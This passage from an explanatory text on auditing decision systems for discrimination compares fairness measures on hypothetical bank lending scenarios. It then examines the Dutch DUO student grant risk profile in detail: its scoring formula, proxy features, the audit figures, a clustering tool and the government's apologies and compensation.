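- **Hidden redlining:** the bank uses its original rule, but 80% of B and only 20% of A have high incomes.

Each extended lift is the highest for refusals of group B in any context of that kind. The path-specific effects are calculated on the assumption that the graph is correct, and the network scores on the assumption that the program keeps only the true arrows.

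| | Redlining | Income only | Open bias | Hidden redlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Extended lift, same income | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Extended lift, same income and neighbourhood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Effect through neighbourhood | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Network score for B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The outcome gap is the same for redlining and open bias, and it does not reveal the hidden redlining. The network score is the same for the bank that lends on income alone and the bank that openly penalises B. Classification rules can distinguish redlining from open bias if the analyst compares the two kinds of context, while path-specific effects distinguish them directly.

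These figures use exact proportions, so they leave out errors due to chance. Even without those errors, significance tests can miss the open bias. Among 1,000 applicants, A and B would not differ significantly in any of the four combinations of income and neighbourhood after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. But pooling the four combinations, as Bickel and colleagues pooled departments, gives a chi-square of about 22, far above the threshold of 3.84.

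## Checking a working system: the Dutch student grant audit

Most of the studies described so far used old public files, but in 2024 auditors followed whole populations of students through a working government system. Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch student finance agency, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to June 2023, it used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for falsely claiming to have moved out. The profile did not include ethnic origin, but the students DUO checked were mainly from migrant families.

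### How DUO chose students

The profile used three features: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's registered address and their parents'. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living nearer their parents got more points. The correction added at most 30 points for certain discrepancies in the recorded ages. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

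For example, a 21-year-old on a lower vocational course who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 85 = 102. A university student of the same age who lived 30 km away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16. The profile also had a problem with category boundaries. A 21-year-old in higher professional education scored 65 at a distance of 5 km but 55 just beyond it, and so was no longer high risk.

DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to investigate. According to its *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), DUO staff had chosen the features from experience and common sense, then set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students. No record remains of how they selected those students. If they had picked people who already looked suspicious, the weights would have reproduced their suspicions.

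DUO staff made the final selection by hand, working down regional lists that showed names and addresses as well as scores. They had instructions to look for students registered near their parents or in crowded homes, and to leave out student houses. Distance from the parents' address therefore affected both the risk score and the manual selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be selected for a home visit.

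### How the pattern came to light

The three features had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, lawyers or journalists had warned DUO that the features might discriminate. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, DUO reviewed the profile, but it checked only for direct discrimination and found none.

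In June 2023, journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency reported figures from lawyers who represented accused students. Of their 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The education minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had been ordered to stop using the profile as soon as the reports were published. The lawyers' figures were a strong warning, but they covered only students who had sought legal help and could not show which stage of the process had caused the pattern.

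DUO had no data on students' origins, so PwC, a consultancy working for the ministry, used migration statistics for postcode areas. It could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. Algorithm Audit rejected PwC's approach because students live in different kinds of housing from their neighbours. Any method that infers group membership from a census has this weakness.

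Its first report instead examined whether the three features predicted misuse, since a feature that didn't predict it would be hard to justify. The auditors used random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017, in which DUO had found 14 and 11 cases of misuse. They compared each pair of categories with a one-sided z-test and found no consistent support for using age or type of education.

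The evidence for distance was stronger in 2014, when 5 of the 21 students living in a different postcode from their parents but within 1 km of them had misused the grant, compared with none of the 137 living more than 50 km away. But in 2017, none of the 24 students in the nearer group had misused it, and no difference between distances was significant.

One result for education is weakly supported because the samples are small. In 2014, 4 of 53 students on higher-level vocational courses had misused the grant, compared with 4 of 169 university students, a significant difference under the z-test. The auditors write that Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, confirmed their results. For these counts, however, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 9%, above the 5% threshold.

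### Following students through the checks

For the second audit, Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. To protect privacy, it released only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals, which cover more than 300,000 students in five different years. A student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

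| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 1,290 | 85.2% |

The last row covers everyone who objected during 2014, including students who first received the grant later that year. DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups.

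Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that earlier evidence had relied on surnames and estimates.

An analyst who treated receiving no visit as the favourable decision would have missed this disparity, because about 96.8% of students with a non-European background and 99.5% of those of Dutch origin received no visit, an outcome ratio of 0.97.

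Algorithm Audit did not test these differences for significance because the data covered every student receiving the grant on a given date and so had no sampling error. A test could still show whether random selection might have produced the pattern. The answer is obvious for the main 2014 result, but some later groups were small. In 2019, for example, staff selected only 40 students whose risk was unknown.

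The origin data also showed which features were proxies. In 2014, 63.3% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was about 42% among students living within 1 km of their parents and 11% among those living more than 50 km away. Age partly offset the effects of education and distance, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores.

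The 2019 figures seem to contradict this only when they include students DUO could not score because their parents' address was unknown. About 70% of those students had a non-European background, and counting them makes students with a non-European background slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. Among the students DUO did score, 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

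### Was misuse more common in one group?

According to the audit's figures, inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. More checking would explain why inspectors found more cases in this group, but not why they found misuse in a larger share of visits.

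Possible explanations are that staff selected the two groups on different grounds, that inspectors judged them differently, or that misuse was more common among the students they visited. Algorithm Audit accepts that the data cannot show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. The random samples, which DUO's selection did not influence, could have shown this, but they contained only 25 cases of misuse in total.

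### Searching for groups without origin data

Few organisations can get a statistics office to link their records to data on origin. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a clustering tool that looks for badly treated groups without knowing anyone's protected attributes. The user supplies the features and an outcome to compare, in this case whether the profile rated a student high risk. The program then works as follows:

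1. It puts everyone into one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it into two groups of people with similar features.
3. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough, then repeats the process until it can make no more splits.
4. It tests whether each cluster's outcomes differ from everyone else's, using a fifth of the records that it set aside at the start.

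The last step improves on an earlier version of the method. In simulations with no real differences, clusters appeared to differ when they were measured on the same data used to form them. Using separate records and a Bonferroni correction kept false alarms to the intended 5%.

The tool can handle numeric features with either k-means or k-modes. K-means uses exact values and groups people around averages, so its results depend on how the analyst scales the features, as with nearest-neighbour methods. K-modes uses categories and counts how many of a person's features differ from the cluster's most common values. Holstege and colleagues chose k-modes because DUO had already divided age and distance into categories. K-modes ignores the order of the categories, so it treats an 18-year-old as no more similar to a 19-year-old than to a 50-year-old.

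They ran it on the 214,599 students from 2014 whose risk was known, then used the origin data to estimate each cluster's make-up.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background | Typical students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | At university, far from parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | In higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | In vocational education, nearer parents |

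The clusters with more high-risk students also had more students with a non-European background, and all the differences in risk were statistically significant. But the match was only partial, because most students in cluster 3 did not have a non-European background and, judging by the percentages, about two-thirds of the students with such a background were in the other clusters.

The tool's task was also easier than in many audits, because the tool used the same three features as the profile. Anyone who read the scoring table could see that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. Neither the table nor the tool could show how many of these students had a non-European background.

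The result also depends on the settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, the highest-risk cluster consisted entirely of students in higher-level vocational education, so it left out students at the lower levels, who had the largest education factor and were the most likely to have a non-European background. That run required at least 25,000 students per cluster, which could hide a smaller group, as a high minimum support does in rule mining.

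### What rules and a causal graph could add

The auditors' published totals are enough for a rough analysis with rule mining and a causal graph, though the auditors used neither. The table shows the share of students DUO selected in 2014. It covers 3,180 students, apparently including some whom inspectors could not visit.

| Risk rating | Non-European background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.5% | 2.3% |
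| Lower | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The rule "non-European background → check" has an extended lift of 2.9. Among high-risk students the lift is still 2.1, so differences in risk ratings cannot explain the whole disparity. The rule for high-risk students covers only 0.7% of all students because checks were rare. A search with a minimum support of 1% would have missed both rules.

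With individual records, rule mining could have tested combinations that the totals do not cover, such as a student living with relatives in a small home near their parents. This might have shown which instructions to staff did the most harm. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, but its study did not examine how the bias arose in the manual selection.

A causal graph could help separate the effect of the profile from that of the manual selection. Staff selected 3.7% of students with a non-European background. If these students had had the same mix of risk ratings as everyone else, but staff had still selected them at the same rates within each rating, that figure would have fallen to 2.2%. If they had kept their own ratings, but staff had selected them at everyone else's rates within each rating, it would have fallen to 0.9%. On these figures, changing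 the manual selection would have reduced their selection rate more than correcting the profile.

This calculation cannot fully separate the two stages, because distance affected both the score and staff's later choices. Within the high-risk group, students with a non-European background may have lived closer to their parents, and staff may have selected them for that reason. Distance is therefore a recanting witness for the effect through the score alone. An auditor who considered both uses of distance unjustified could avoid the problem by measuring their combined effect. This would require selection data broken down by both distance and origin, which the published totals do not provide.

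### The government's response

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), it cited Algorithm Audit's first report and said that type of education had not been a justified criterion. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for any of the three features.

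According to a timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. The next month, the government decided to reverse all the fines and repayment demands that resulted from the risk-based checks since 2012. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) put the expected cost at 61 million euros for about 10,000 current and former students. A few dozen of them were due to receive the first payments in early 2025, and DUO began the wider repayments that September.

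The government announced damages on top of these repayments in April 2026, when the education minister accepted that the state was liable. The minister's letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), sets out two standard offers. The government will offer 500 euros to about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty, and 2,000 euros plus interest to about 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return their grant. Those in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. People checked during trials of the method between 2009 and 2012 can also apply.

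The ministry expects the scheme to cost 80 million euros, about half of it for administration. It planned to start the scheme after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to people who were living with their parents. The minister accepts this because DUO had based its decisions on unlawfully obtained evidence.

In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism cited DUO when it advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The commission warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce unlawful distinctions.
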